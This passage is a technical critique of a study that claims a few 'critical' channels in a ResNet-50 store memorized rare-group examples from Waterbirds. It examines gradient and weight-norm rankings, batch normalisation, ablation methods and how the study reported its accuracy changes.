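The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant from *w* to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample. The function 1 − e^(−5*x*) rises by 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. Using that slope to estimate the effect of setting *x* to zero would give about 3% of the true value. Here *x* is a model input, but the arithmetic is the same for a weight.

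The score is even less useful for whole filters under batch normalisation, because it is always zero when the network uses batch statistics. Adding more terms to the expansion doesn't help, because the loss stays constant as the weights shrink until they reach zero, so every derivative along that path is also zero. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the first- and second-order constraints from the filter's invariance to rescaling.

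The gradient norm of such a filter is usually nonzero, but it measures how fast the loss changes as the filter turns, whereas removal shortens the filter without turning it. These two movements are at right angles, so a large gradient norm is not even a rough first-order estimate of what removal will do. Kosson and colleagues note that the same geometry can apply to a row of a weight matrix if the network normalises that row's output over the batch. Transformers usually normalise across the features at one position instead, so a single neuron in ViT-Small doesn't have this problem.

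In Molchanov and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, the accuracy of the score depended heavily on where they measured the gradient. They attached a "gate", a multiplier fixed at 1, to each channel and used the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate as the score. For the first convolution in each block, the score's agreement with the effect of actually removing the channel was 0.275 with the gate before batch normalisation and 0.955 with the gate after it. A second-order estimate raised the 0.275 only to 0.376. Placing the gate after the normalisation works because setting it to zero also removes the channel's learned scale and shift.

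Another option is to multiply each weight by its gradient, square the products and add them. Squares cannot cancel, so this sum is usually not zero under batch normalisation, and rescaling the filter doesn't change it. Molchanov and colleagues recommend it for large sets of weights, where they found that the sum without squaring correlates very poorly with true importance because the average gradients approach zero as training converges.

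The estimate also treats units as independent. If someone removes units 1 and 2 together, the expansion contains an extra term, *w*₁ᵀ*H*₁₂*w*₂, that neither unit's score includes. *OrthoReg* (2020) points out that filters in the same layer are often highly correlated, so adding up their separate scores can be misleading. Molchanov and colleagues handle this by removing a few filters at a time and recomputing the scores. When they removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101 in one step and then retrained, the error was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for gradual removal. A list of the top three channels for a rare group has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the second and third channels were scored while the first was still in the network.

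### Well-fitted pictures barely count

The loss gradient gives the most weight to pictures that the network gets wrong. For a classifier with two classes, let *m* be the margin, meaning the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the other one, and let *p* be the probability of the correct label. The cross-entropy loss then satisfies

∇*L* = −(1 − *p*) ∇*m*.

The factor 1 − *p* is close to one when the network is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right, which is called saturation. With any number of classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's final scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector for the correct label. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) therefore approximates the size of an example's gradient by the size of this error vector.

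Saturation doesn't affect the ranking for a single picture, because the factor 1 − *p* is the same for every unit, but in a group it determines how much each picture contributes. Suppose the bird classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on pictures it gets right and 0.2 on pictures it gets wrong. Among landbirds on water, the 96 misclassified pictures would then have 98% of the weight. Among landbirds on land, the 93 misclassified pictures would have 52% of the weight, despite being less than 3% of the group.

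This is awkward for a study of memorization, because the network gets memorized pictures right in training, so they contribute least to the ranking. A channel ranked high for landbirds on water may be one whose weights would need to change to correct the remaining errors, rather than one that stores the correct answers. Using the gradient of the average margin instead of the loss would give every picture the same factor.

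Language models show the same effect. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 paragraphs that a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, could recite from its training data with 50 that it couldn't. The gradients were larger for the paragraphs it had not memorized. But the gradients were also distributed differently across layers for the two sets, so smaller gradients can still help locate memorization within the model.

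### Why two groups can have the same ranking

A group's gradient ranking can look specific to that group when it isn't. Suppose the training set consists of *n*_A majority pictures and *n*_B minority pictures, with average losses *L*_A and *L*_B. Standard training minimises

*L* = (*n*_A *L*_A + *n*_B *L*_B) / (*n*_A + *n*_B).

At a stationary point, where the gradient of *L* is zero, the two groups' gradients must cancel:

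*g*_B = −(*n*_A / *n*_B) *g*_A.

Tran and colleagues prove this for the gradient of the whole network and conclude that the smaller group has the larger gradient norm. The next step is a derivation from their result, which they neither state nor test. If two vectors are proportional, so are their corresponding parts, including the part that belongs to unit *i*:

‖*g*_B(*i*)‖ = (*n*_A / *n*_B) ‖*g*_A(*i*)‖ for every unit *i*.

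The factor is the same for all units, so ranking them by either group's gradient norm gives the same order. Waterbirds has 4,555 majority and 240 minority pictures, which makes the minority norm about 19 times larger at every channel. That ratio depends only on the number of pictures in each group, so it would be the same for 240 pictures chosen at random from the training set before training.

Tran and colleagues' experiments fit the idea that group size drives the gradient norm. In a collection of face photographs, smaller groups had larger gradient norms. When Tran and colleagues repeated the pictures of men 5, 10 or 20 times in the training set, the men's gradient norm eventually fell below the women's.

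Real networks will satisfy the equation only approximately, and there are several reasons why it may fail:

- With four groups, only the weighted sum of all four gradients has to be zero, so the four lists can differ. Each group's list must still match the list for all the other pictures combined. For waterbirds on land, that means the other 4,739 pictures, with norms about 85 times smaller.
- Training may stop early. You and colleagues keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which need not be near a stationary point.
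- If the network fits every picture almost perfectly, each group's gradient approaches zero separately. The total can then be tiny without any cancellation between groups, and the equation says nothing about the rankings.
- Data augmentation changes the loss that training minimises. You and colleagues randomly crop, flip, rotate and distort their pictures, so gradients on the original pictures need not cancel. Batch normalisation has a similar effect if the statistics used for the ranking differ from those used in training.
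- Weight decay adds its own term to the gradient. At a stationary point of the full training objective, the groups' gradients must balance that term instead of summing to zero. This doesn't apply to the bird classifier, which You and colleagues trained without weight decay.

Computing the gradient on the whole training set as well shows how close a network is to the two-group result. If this gradient is much smaller at a unit than the majority's weighted contribution, the two groups' contributions nearly cancel there, and the minority list adds almost no information about that unit.

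### Scores that can single out a group

Comparing the two groups' gradient norms doesn't solve the problem either at a two-group stationary point. The ratio of the norms is 19 for every channel, so all the channels tie, and subtracting one norm from the other gives the same ranking as before. A useful comparison needs quantities that don't cancel between groups.

One such quantity is the average squared gradient. Instead of averaging the gradients and then taking the length, one squares each picture's slope for a weight and then averages the squares. This is the diagonal of what statisticians call the empirical Fisher information matrix. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use it to make a network forget chosen training examples. They explain that removing every weight with non-zero importance for those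 examples would ruin the network, because the rest of the data depends on many of the same weights. They therefore select a weight only if

importance on the chosen examples > α × importance on all the data,

where α sets how specialised the weight must be. They then shrink the selected weights in proportion to how specialised they are. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this rule with α = 10. A variant described in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) divides each ratio by the largest one in its layer.

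To score a whole unit, one can add up the squared slopes of its weights before taking the ratio. Rescaling a filter doesn't change the ratio, because it changes the top and bottom by the same factor. For rare groups, saturation has an even stronger effect, as the squares contain (1 − *p*)² instead of 1 − *p*. Since the group is part of the full dataset, its ratio can be at most one divided by its share of the data. This limit is about 86 for waterbirds on land but only 1.4 for landbirds on land, so a threshold of 10 could never select a unit for the larger group. Comparing each group with the pictures outside it removes the limit.

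A control set can also be part of the objective. Stoehr and colleagues raise the loss on memorized paragraphs while penalising any change in the model's predictions on other paragraphs. The penalty is at its minimum before any weight has changed, so its gradient is zero then. The control set therefore can't affect which weights have the largest gradients at the start, though it does affect later training.

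Stoehr and colleagues then changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. This disrupted the memorized paragraphs more, and the others less, than changing all the weights did. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work. Changing a few high-gradient weights is therefore enough to alter the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the memorized text is stored in them, since a large gradient means that a small change to a weight has a large effect.

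Matched examples give a more precise comparison. The construction of Waterbirds makes this easy: one can paste the same bird onto land and onto water, then look for units whose response to the change of background alters the margin. Researchers do something similar with language models in attribution patching, which compares two prompts that differ in a chosen respect. If a unit's output is *a* on the first prompt and *a*′ on the second, the estimated effect of swapping in the second output is

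(*a*′ − *a*) · (gradient of the model's output with respect to *a*).

One backward pass gives this estimate for every unit, while exact swaps need a separate run for each. But this estimate is also first-order, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for its errors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses one source of error, attention weights close to zero. A big enough change in the underlying score can make such a weight large, but the slope at the starting point barely reflects this.

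The errors can also be very uneven. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of the early language model GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the test error. A few errors that large could change the top of a ranking even if most estimates were accurate, so it is worth measuring the exact effect of the highest-ranked units before drawing conclusions.

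## Measuring how far the two rankings agree

You et al. found that removing the top units by weight norm affects accuracy in much the same way as removing the top units by gradient norm. They explain this by overlap between the units the two rankings select. The size of the overlap affects what the removals can show. If both rankings select the same three channels, the two experiments are the same experiment and their results have to match. If the rankings select different channels, at least two separate sets of channels have the effect, which fits less well with the idea that a few special channels store what the network has learned about rare pictures.

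### Four measures of agreement

Suppose we take the top *k* of a network's *M* units from each ranking. Let *q* = *k*/*M* be the fraction taken and *s* the number of units in both top-*k* sets. For the Spearman correlation, *d* is the difference between a unit's two ranks, and the sum runs over all *M* units.

| Measure | Formula | Value for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of a top unit in the other ranking | 100 × (units ranked below it) / *M* | Anywhere from 0 to 100, evenly spread |
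| Shared fraction | *s* / *k* | *q* |
| Jaccard index | *s* / (2*k* − *s*) | About *q* / (2 − *q*) |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*M*(*M*² − 1)) | 0 |

Percentiles show when a unit only just misses the top set, which the two set measures ignore. But in a large network, a unit with a high percentile can still be far from the top, since about 1,300 of ResNet-50's channels rank above the 95th percentile. The result can also depend on which ranking the top units are taken from. The channels with the largest gradients may all have large weights even when the channels with the largest weights have ordinary gradients.

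The shared fraction is the easiest to interpret, but it treats a unit that just misses the cut like one at the bottom of the list. The fraction expected by chance rises with *k*, and is 10% for a top tenth like the one Chen and colleagues compared. For the top three of 26,560 channels, two unrelated rankings would share a channel in only about one network in 3,000, so even one shared channel would be good evidence that the rankings are related.

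When both sets have the same size, the Jaccard index contains the same information as the shared fraction on a different scale, and it can't be interpreted without knowing that size. Two random sets that each contain 30% of the units have a Jaccard index of about 0.18. For two sets that each contain 0.01% of the units, the same value would mean that they share 30% of their members, about 3,000 times the fraction expected by chance.

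The Spearman correlation doesn't require a choice of *k*, but it mostly reflects units that nobody plans to remove. It can also be statistically significant when the rankings barely agree. For unrelated rankings of 26,560 units, its standard deviation is about 0.006, so a negligible correlation of 0.05 would be highly significant.

A small example shows how a high correlation can coexist with completely different top units. Twenty units have these ranks:

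| Units | Rank by weight norm | Rank by gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| D, E, F | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| The other 14 | 7 to 20 | Same as by weight norm |

Six units move by three places each, so Σ*d*² = 54 and the correlation is 1 − 324/7,980 = 0.96. The top-3 sets have no unit in common but the top-6 sets are identical, so the shared fraction rises from 0 to 1 when *k* goes from 3 to 6. Conversely, if the two rankings agree on the first three units but put the other 17 in opposite orders, the top-3 sets are identical but the correlation is −0.23.

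For an experiment that removes three channels, the relevant number is the shared fraction at *k* = 3. Plotting the shared fraction for many values of *k* would also show whether the lists start to agree a little further down.

### What the percentiles show for the bird classifier

You et al. compared the rankings using percentiles. They took the 0.01% of units with the largest gradients and found each unit's percentile by weight norm, then took the 0.01% with the largest weight norms and found each unit's percentile by gradient. In the histograms of both sets of percentiles, the units cluster in the two highest bins, which cover the 95th to 100th percentiles.

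ResNet-50's convolutional layers have 26,560 output channels, so 0.01% is about three channels, while the top 5% is 1,328. If the three channels with the largest gradients were scattered at random within the top 5% by weight norm, all three would be in the two highest bins, but the chance that any of them was also among the three with the largest weights would be only about 0.7%. The histograms are therefore compatible with top-3 lists that share no channels.

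The clustering is still unlikely to be an accident, since three channels chosen at random would all be in the top 5% only once in 8,000 tries. Batch normalisation makes the result more surprising, because lengthening a filter shrinks its gradient by the same factor. If the product of the two norms were unrelated to filter length, longer filters would tend to have smaller gradients, and the rankings would tend to disagree. Something must be counteracting that tendency.

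It is unclear which pictures You et al. used to compute the gradients for the histograms. Agreement between the weight norm and a gradient computed on the whole training set would be weak evidence about waterbirds on land. To check how stable the gradient ranking is, one could split the 56 waterbirds on land into two halves, rank the channels on each half, and compare the two lists. If the lists share only one of their top three channels, there is little reason to expect the weight norm to match the gradient ranking much better.

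Strong agreement between the rankings would not necessarily support the claim that certain units serve the rare group, waterbirds on land. The weight-norm list is the same for every group, so gradient-norm lists that closely match it must also resemble each other. If the gradient-norm lists for two groups each share 90% of their top units with the weight-norm list, they share at least 80% with each other. Any units that matter only to the rare group would have to be among those the lists don't share.

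### Channels or something smaller?

The figure of three channels depends on what You and colleagues mean by "neuron". They define neurons in ResNet-50 as "channels in a convolutional kernel", which most naturally means output channels. But a layer of shape 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 also has 256 input channels, so the phrase could refer to a kernel slice, the single 3 × 3 grid that connects one input channel to one output channel. The number of units differs enormously between these readings:

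| Meaning of "neuron" | Number in ResNet-50's convolutions | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Output channel | 26,560 | 3 |
| Kernel slice | 13,385,920 | 1,339 |
| Single weight | 23,454,912 | 2,345 |

The vertical axes of the histograms go up to 300 units in one direction and 600 in the other. Three channels could not produce bars that high, and even combining the top three from all ten training runs would give only 30. The histograms therefore probably count kernel slices or single weights, although the text describes channels. Confirming this would require the code that produced the histograms, because the paper leaves it unclear.

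This also matters for the removal experiments if they used the same code. Removing three channels can delete thousands of weights, whereas removing three 3 × 3 slices deletes only 27. A large change in accuracy would be much more remarkable if only the slices had been removed.

The percentile evidence is weak whatever the answer, because the top 5% is 500 times as large as the top 0.01%. If the 1,339 slices with the largest gradients were scattered at random within the top 5% by weight norm, only two or three of them (about 0.2%) would also be in the top 0.01%.

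### Weight decay can make the rankings identical

One possible reason for agreement has nothing to do with rare groups. Suppose training minimises the average loss *L* plus a weight-decay penalty (λ/2)‖*w*‖². At a stationary point, the gradients of the two terms cancel:

∇*L*(*w*) = −λ*w*.

This also holds for the part of the gradient that belongs to each unit *i*, so

‖*g*ᵢ‖ = λ‖*w*ᵢ‖ for every unit *i*.

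The gradient norm is then the weight norm times a constant, so the two rankings are identical. The gradient *g* is that of the data loss alone, averaged over the full training set. Including the penalty would make the gradient zero.

Good and colleagues draw a related conclusion for pruning. They modify the weight-times-gradient score by removing the penalty's contribution to the gradient. For a single weight θ, their score is

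|−θ∇*L*ₚ + εθ²|,

where *L*ₚ is the loss including the penalty and ε is the strength of the weight decay. At a local optimum, ∇*L*ₚ is zero and the score becomes εθ², which ranks weights by size. Good and colleagues see this as a principled reason why pruning by size works for networks trained with weight decay. They don't discuss the gradient norm, but the same cancellation applies to it.

The agreement in this case has some meaning. Under weight decay, a unit can keep large weights only if the gradient of the data loss balances the decay, so large weights indicate that shrinking the unit would raise the average loss. But the gradient adds no information to that, so agreement between the two rankings is no stronger evidence than one ranking alone.

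The identity also says little about a rare group. With *n*_A majority and *n*_B minority pictures, only the weighted sum of the two groups' gradients has to match the weights:

*n*_A *g*_A + *n*_B *g*_B = −(*n*_A + *n*_B) λ*w*.

The minority's own gradient can point in another direction and produce a different ranking.

The identity cannot explain the agreement in the bird classifier, for two reasons. The first is batch normalisation. Taking the dot product of both sides of the identity with *w* gives

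*w*·∇*L*(*w*) = −λ‖*w*‖².

For a filter followed by batch normalisation, the left side of the identity is always zero, because changing the filter's length doesn't change the loss. With weight decay, the right side is negative for any nonzero filter, so such a filter can't reach the stationary point that the identity requires. Batch normalisation follows every convolution in ResNet-50, so this rules out the identity for all 26,560 channels.

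The other reason is that You et al. trained without weight decay. With λ = 0, the identity reduces to the gradient being zero, which implies nothing about which channels have large weights. Any similar relation left over from pretraining on ImageNet would involve the loss on ImageNet pictures rather than on bird pictures.

Weight decay could matter more for transformers, which usually have no batch normalisation. But AdamW, their usual training algorithm, applies weight decay separately and divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. When weight decay and the gradient updates balance, the average gradient after this division equals −λ*w*. The raw gradient norm therefore gives the same ranking as the weight norm only if typical gradient sizes are similar across units. For ordinary weight decay, one can check the identity by computing the cosine between each unit's weights and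 its gradient on the full training set, which should be −1 if the identity holds.

### Agreement because of shared layers

The rankings may also agree because both norms are biased towards filters with many weights, and so favour the same layers. In ResNet-50, the largest filters have 4,608 weights each. There are 1,536 of these near the end of the network, and they make up 5.8% of all channels.

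If these channels filled the top of both lists in unrelated orders, each of the three channels with the largest gradients would have an 86% chance of being in the top 5% by weight norm. That would produce the kind of clustering that You et al. report, even if the gradient carried no information about which filters within a layer have large weights.

Kernel slices have the same problem. About 9.4% of the slices in ResNet-50 contain 9 or 49 weights, and the rest contain one. If the larger slices came first in both rankings, again in unrelated orders, about 53% of the slices with the largest gradients would also be in the top 5% by weight norm.

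Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of weights would remove only part of the difference between layers, because layers also differ in other ways, such as how strongly the loss gradient reaches them. You et al. plot how the units with the largest gradients are distributed across ResNet-50. Comparing this with the same plot for the weight norm would show whether the two rankings favour the same layers.

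Shared layers can even hide complete disagreement, as in this example with two layers of three channels each:

| Layer | Weight norms of its channels | Gradient norms of the same channels |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 11, 10 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Y | 3, 2, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

Both top-3 sets consist of the channels in layer X, so the shared fraction is 1, and the Spearman correlation over all six channels is 0.54. Within each layer, however, the channel with the largest weights has the smallest gradient, and the correlation is −1.

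The histograms can't rule this out if units are ranked across the whole network. The methods section describes the ranks as relative to "all neurons in the convolutional layer", which could mean that units are ranked within each layer. But the figure caption refers to the entire network, and You and colleagues call both rankings global in their slides.

A shuffling test would separate the effect of layers from agreement within them:

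1. Compute both norms for every channel, using the group of interest for the gradient, and record the overlap between the two network-wide lists.
2. Shuffle the gradient norms among the channels of each layer, so that every layer keeps the same values but they belong to different channels.
3. Compute the overlap again, and repeat the shuffling about 1,000 times.
4. Compare the original overlap with the shuffled ones.

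If the original overlap is typical of the shuffled ones, layer membership is enough to explain it. The overlap expected by chance can be much higher when layers are taken into account. For example, if the top three channels on both lists all come from ResNet-50's first layer, which has only 64 channels, two unrelated rankings of that layer would share at least one of their top three about 14% of the time. Ignoring layers would put the chance at 0.03%.

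You and colleagues could run an even simpler test with lists they already have. For their layer-by-layer removals, they selected the top three channels in each layer by each criterion, which gives two lists of 159 channels across ResNet-50's 53 convolutional layers. If the two rankings were unrelated within layers, the lists would share two or three channels on average. An overlap of 30 or 40 would show that channels with large weights also tend to have large gradients compared with others in the same layer.

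## What happens to each group when top-ranked units are removed

A ranking only suggests which units might matter. Testing whether a group of pictures depends on them requires disabling them and running the network again. You et al. disabled the top channels from both rankings, and accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on the rare bird pictures and by about 2 points on the common ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how they disabled the channels and how many pictures each percentage is based on.

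### Ways to disable a unit

One can change a unit's weights or overwrite its output while the network runs.

| Operation | What it changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the weights | Weights | 0 |
| Random re-initialisation | Weights | New random numbers |
| Added noise | Weights or output | Old value plus a random number |
| Zeroing the output | Output | 0 |
| Mean replacement | Output | The unit's average output over a dataset |
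| Resampling | Output | The unit's output on a different input |

None of these fully removes the unit from the network, because the next layer always receives some number in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. They worked with pairs of true and false statements in language models, but the arithmetic is the same for one bird pasted onto two backgrounds. Suppose a unit outputs *a* on the picture being tested and *a*′ on its partner, and let *m* be the midpoint of the two. Replacing the output with *v* then has a dose of

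λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*).

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged. At 0, the unit gives the same output for both pictures, and at −1 it gives for each picture the output it normally gives for its partner.

For example, suppose a unit outputs 2 when the bird is on water and 6 when it is on land. Replacing the output with the midpoint, 4, gives both pictures a dose of 0. Replacing it with 0 gives the water picture a dose of 2 and the land picture a dose of −2. An output of 0 is further from the land value than the output for a real water picture, so if later layers use this unit as evidence of land, zeroing it pushes both pictures towards "waterbird".

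Ablating a unit also changes the activity of later units. In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that counteract an earlier neuron, and do so less as the earlier neuron's signal weakens. A change in accuracy therefore combines the loss of the ablated unit's own contribution with the effects of the resulting changes in later units.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled a random half of the attention neurons in several transformers. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or mean replacement, and to 39.3% with values resampled from images of random pixels. The language model Mistral 7B fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with means and between 18% and 27% with resampling. Mean replacement can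 also do more damage than zero replacement, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in their image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

The number of units replaced matters too. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when they replaced only the parts a language model needed for a prediction. When they replaced everything except those parts, the model kept 33% of its predictions with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

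The average weight is often close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares setting weights to zero with setting them to the mean of their matrix, and finds very similar effects because the mean is tiny. But in a convolutional network, the next layer can turn zero weights into a large output.

### A zeroed filter still has an output

A zeroed filter followed by batch normalisation has the same output for every picture. In the formula that *ResRep* (2020) gives for the two steps together, that output is

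*y* = β − γμ/σ.

Here μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation. Before the removal, the channel's average output was about β, so zeroing the filter moves that average by −γμ/σ.

Zeroing a filter can make one channel's output zero after the ReLU and raise another's to a high constant value. Suppose γ = 1, β = 0.2, μ = −1.5 and σ = 0.5. The channel's output before the ReLU normally averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Zeroing the filter makes it 3.2 everywhere, three standard deviations above the old average, and the ReLU leaves that value unchanged. If μ were +1.5, the output would be −2.8, which the ReLU would turn into zero.

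| What is set to zero | Statistics in use | Output of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | Stored | β − γμ/σ |
| Filter weights | Current batch | β |
| Filter weights, γ and β | Either | 0 |

The middle row is equivalent to mean replacement. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) assumes the case in the last row when it describes pruning a channel. Ye and colleagues handle constant channels by folding the constant into the next layer's bias or stored mean, which is exact except near the padded edges of the image.

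You and colleagues say they removed units by masking channels of the convolutional kernel, but they do not mention the normalisation that follows. They probably zeroed only the filter weights and normalised with stored statistics. Their re-initialisation experiment is evidence for stored statistics, because small random weights had nearly the same effect as zeros. With batch statistics, the normalisation would have scaled even a tiny random filter up to full strength, so the two operations should have had different effects.

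If so, each removed channel had the constant output β − γμ/σ. This constant contains no information about the picture, but it can still make the network more likely to answer "waterbird" for every picture. Repeating the removals with β as the output would separate this effect from the loss of the channel's information.

### The removal experiments on Waterbirds

You et al. zeroed the channels with the largest gradient norms or weight norms in a ResNet-50 that had gone through standard training, and measured the change in accuracy for each group.

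The paper's main text describes these accuracies as measured on training pictures, but its methods section says that all reported accuracies come from the test set. The numbers fit the training set. Before any removal, accuracy was 47.83% on landbirds on water and 69.64% on waterbirds on land, which matches 88 of 184 and 39 of 56 training pictures. The test set has 2,255 and 642 pictures in these groups, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024), and no whole number of correct predictions out of those totals rounds to either percentage.

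With the gradient criterion, the largest change in a minority group was 11.96 points, after the removal of two channels. The largest change in a majority group was 2.15 points, after the removal of three. With the weight-norm criterion, removing a single channel had these effects:

| Group | Accuracy before | Change | Change in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 1.00 points | 35 |
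| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 4.90 points | 9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 3.57 points | 2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 0.38 points | 4 |

The last column is derived from the group sizes and is not in the paper. The paper also reports results for removing two, three, five and ten channels by weight norm, and the minority groups still changed more than the majority groups when ten were removed.

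They tried two gentler operations on the same channels. The first replaced the weights with random numbers of standard deviation 0.005, which changed minority accuracy by 2 to 12 points and majority accuracy by 0 to 2.6 points. The second added random numbers of the same size to the existing weights. Minority accuracy again changed more than majority accuracy, but all the changes were much smaller.

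The small effect of noise is unsurprising because the noise is small compared with the weights. For a filter with 2,304 weights, noise of this size has a length of about 0.24. If the weights are typically around 0.03, the filter's length is about 1.4, roughly six times that of the noise. Morcos and colleagues instead added noise to each unit's output and scaled it to how much that output normally varies, which makes the disturbance comparable across units.

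You et al. conclude that both criteria find a few "critical neurons" on which accuracy for the minority groups depends, while accuracy for the majority groups depends on the network as a whole. They also report that removal changes test accuracy less than training accuracy, as one would expect if the channels mainly store information about particular training images.

### The same test in every layer

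In a further experiment, You and colleagues removed the top three channels from one convolutional layer at a time. Removal consistently changed accuracy more in the minority groups. The layers with this effect were spread over the early part of the network rather than concentrated at the end.

The experiment involves 159 channels for each criterion, which makes it harder to say that the memory sits in three channels. If removing the top three from most layers disturbs predictions on the rare pictures, then those predictions depend on channels throughout the network. You et al. accept that memorization can be distributed across layers, but this fits poorly with their statement that minority accuracy may depend on three channels or fewer.

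Early layers in ResNet-50 may stand out because they are narrower, so removing three channels removes a larger share of the layer. Three channels make up 4.7% of a layer with 64 channels but only 0.15% of a layer with 2,048. Removing the same fraction of each layer would show whether early layers still stand out.

Memorized examples may also be sensitive to the removal of almost any unit. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on data with some of the labels shuffled, so that the networks could fit those labels only by memorizing them. When they removed units in random order, these networks lost training accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels.

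### From percentages to pictures

The minority groups are small, so large percentage changes in them correspond to few pictures. The 11.96-point change for landbirds on water is 22 of 184 pictures. The 2.15-point change in a majority group is about 75 pictures if the group is landbirds on land, or 23 if it is waterbirds on water, so at least as many pictures changed there as among landbirds on water. For waterbirds on land, You and colleagues report a change of 10.72 points, which is six pictures.

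A percentage is still the right measure of how sensitive a typical picture in the group is. But the claim that a channel serves the minority and hardly affects the majority is about what the channel does, and a channel whose removal changes the answer on 75 common landbirds also has a role in the majority group. The gradient experiments can't test this claim if each group had its own list of channels. In that case, the 2.15 points come from removing the majority group's own top channels, and nobody has reported what happens to common landbirds when the channels selected for landbirds on water are removed.

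Accuracy on landbirds on land was already 97.34%, so it could rise by at most 2.66 points, while accuracy on landbirds on water could rise by up to 52 points. This matters because You and colleagues define the change as an absolute value, which makes a rise look the same as a fall. Their text mostly describes the changes as drops.

Averaging absolute changes over random trials can also create an apparent effect in small groups. Suppose noise makes the network classify one more waterbird on land correctly in half of the trials and one fewer in the other half. The average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 1.8 points. Among the 3,498 landbirds on land, the same noise gives an average absolute change of 0.03 points.

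### Did accuracy rise or fall?

You et al. give signed changes for re-initialisation and noise but not for zeroing. Some of the noise figures in that table are also inconsistent with their comparison of training and test accuracy. The last digits of the zeroing results are another clue.

Removing one channel changed accuracy on landbirds on water by a reported 4.90 points, which suggests that accuracy fell and that the paper's changes are differences between rounded percentages. The change must be nine of the 184 pictures, but that is 4.891%, which rounds to 4.89. A fall from 88 correct pictures to 79 would take the rounded accuracy from 47.83% to 42.93%, a difference of 4.90 points. A rise from 88 to 97 would take it to 52.72%, a difference of 4.89 points.

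The same calculation works for several other reported changes:

| Group and removal | Reported | If accuracy fell | If accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water, one channel by weight norm | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.89 |
| Waterbirds on water, one channel by weight norm | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds on land, largest change discussed above | 10.72 | 10.71 | 10.72 |
| Landbirds on water, two channels by gradient | 11.96 | 11.96 | 11.95 |
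| Landbirds on land, three channels by gradient | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.15 |

The last row lists the 2.15 points under landbirds on land because no whole number of waterbirds on water produces that figure. The 1.00 and 3.57 points in the earlier table are the same in both directions, so they don't help with this assignment.

This inference relies on hundredths of a percentage point and assumes that the figures come from one network. The methods section describes averages over ten runs, but all four starting accuracies match whole numbers of correctly classified pictures, which would be unlikely for averages. A single misprint could still reverse the result in any one row. Publishing the signed changes would settle the matter.

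If the directions of the changes are right, the results do not look like memory loss. The network classified six more waterbirds on land correctly after a removal that was meant to erase what it had memorized about them. Removing the three channels with the largest gradients for landbirds on land reduced the errors in that group from 93 to 18. Large gradients come mostly from pictures that the network gets wrong, so these channels may have helped cause the errors.

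### One shift can produce the contrast

After the channel with the largest weight norm was removed, accuracy seems to have fallen on landbirds on water and risen on waterbirds on water. This pattern would appear if the network had become slightly more likely to predict "waterbird". How large would the changes be if this shift were the same for every picture?

A simple model uses the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(correct / incorrect). If the network's scores have the same bell-shaped (logistic) spread in every group, shifting all the scores equally changes each group's log-odds by the same amount. For landbirds on water, the log-odds start at ln(88/96) = −0.09. A shift of 0.2 towards "waterbird" lowers them to −0.29, or an accuracy of 42.9%. The same shift raises the log-odds for waterbirds.

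| Group | Reported change | Change predicted by a shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1.00 points, direction unknown | Fall of 0.57 |
| Landbirds on water | 4.90 points, probably a fall | Fall of 4.95 |
| Waterbirds on land | 3.57 points, direction unknown | Rise of 4.06 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.38 points, probably a rise | Rise of 0.42 |

The prediction is within half a point of the reported size in every group. The model has one adjustable number, chosen here to fit the data, and its prediction is too low by 15 pictures for landbirds on land. The fit shows that one disturbance, applied equally to all pictures, can change minority accuracy about ten times as much as majority accuracy, though it doesn't prove that such a shift occurred. Accuracy near 50% changes much more easily than accuracy near 97% because more pictures are close to the decision boundary.

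The zeroed filter's constant output could plausibly cause such a shift. A channel that carried information about water or land could too, so the mechanism is unclear from the model.

It also can't fully explain the effect of removing more channels. When three channels are removed instead of one, the change is smaller for landbirds on water and larger for waterbirds on land. If the channels stored what the network had memorized about rare pictures, removing more of them should generally hurt both groups more. A growing shift towards "waterbird" should also make both changes larger, with opposite signs.

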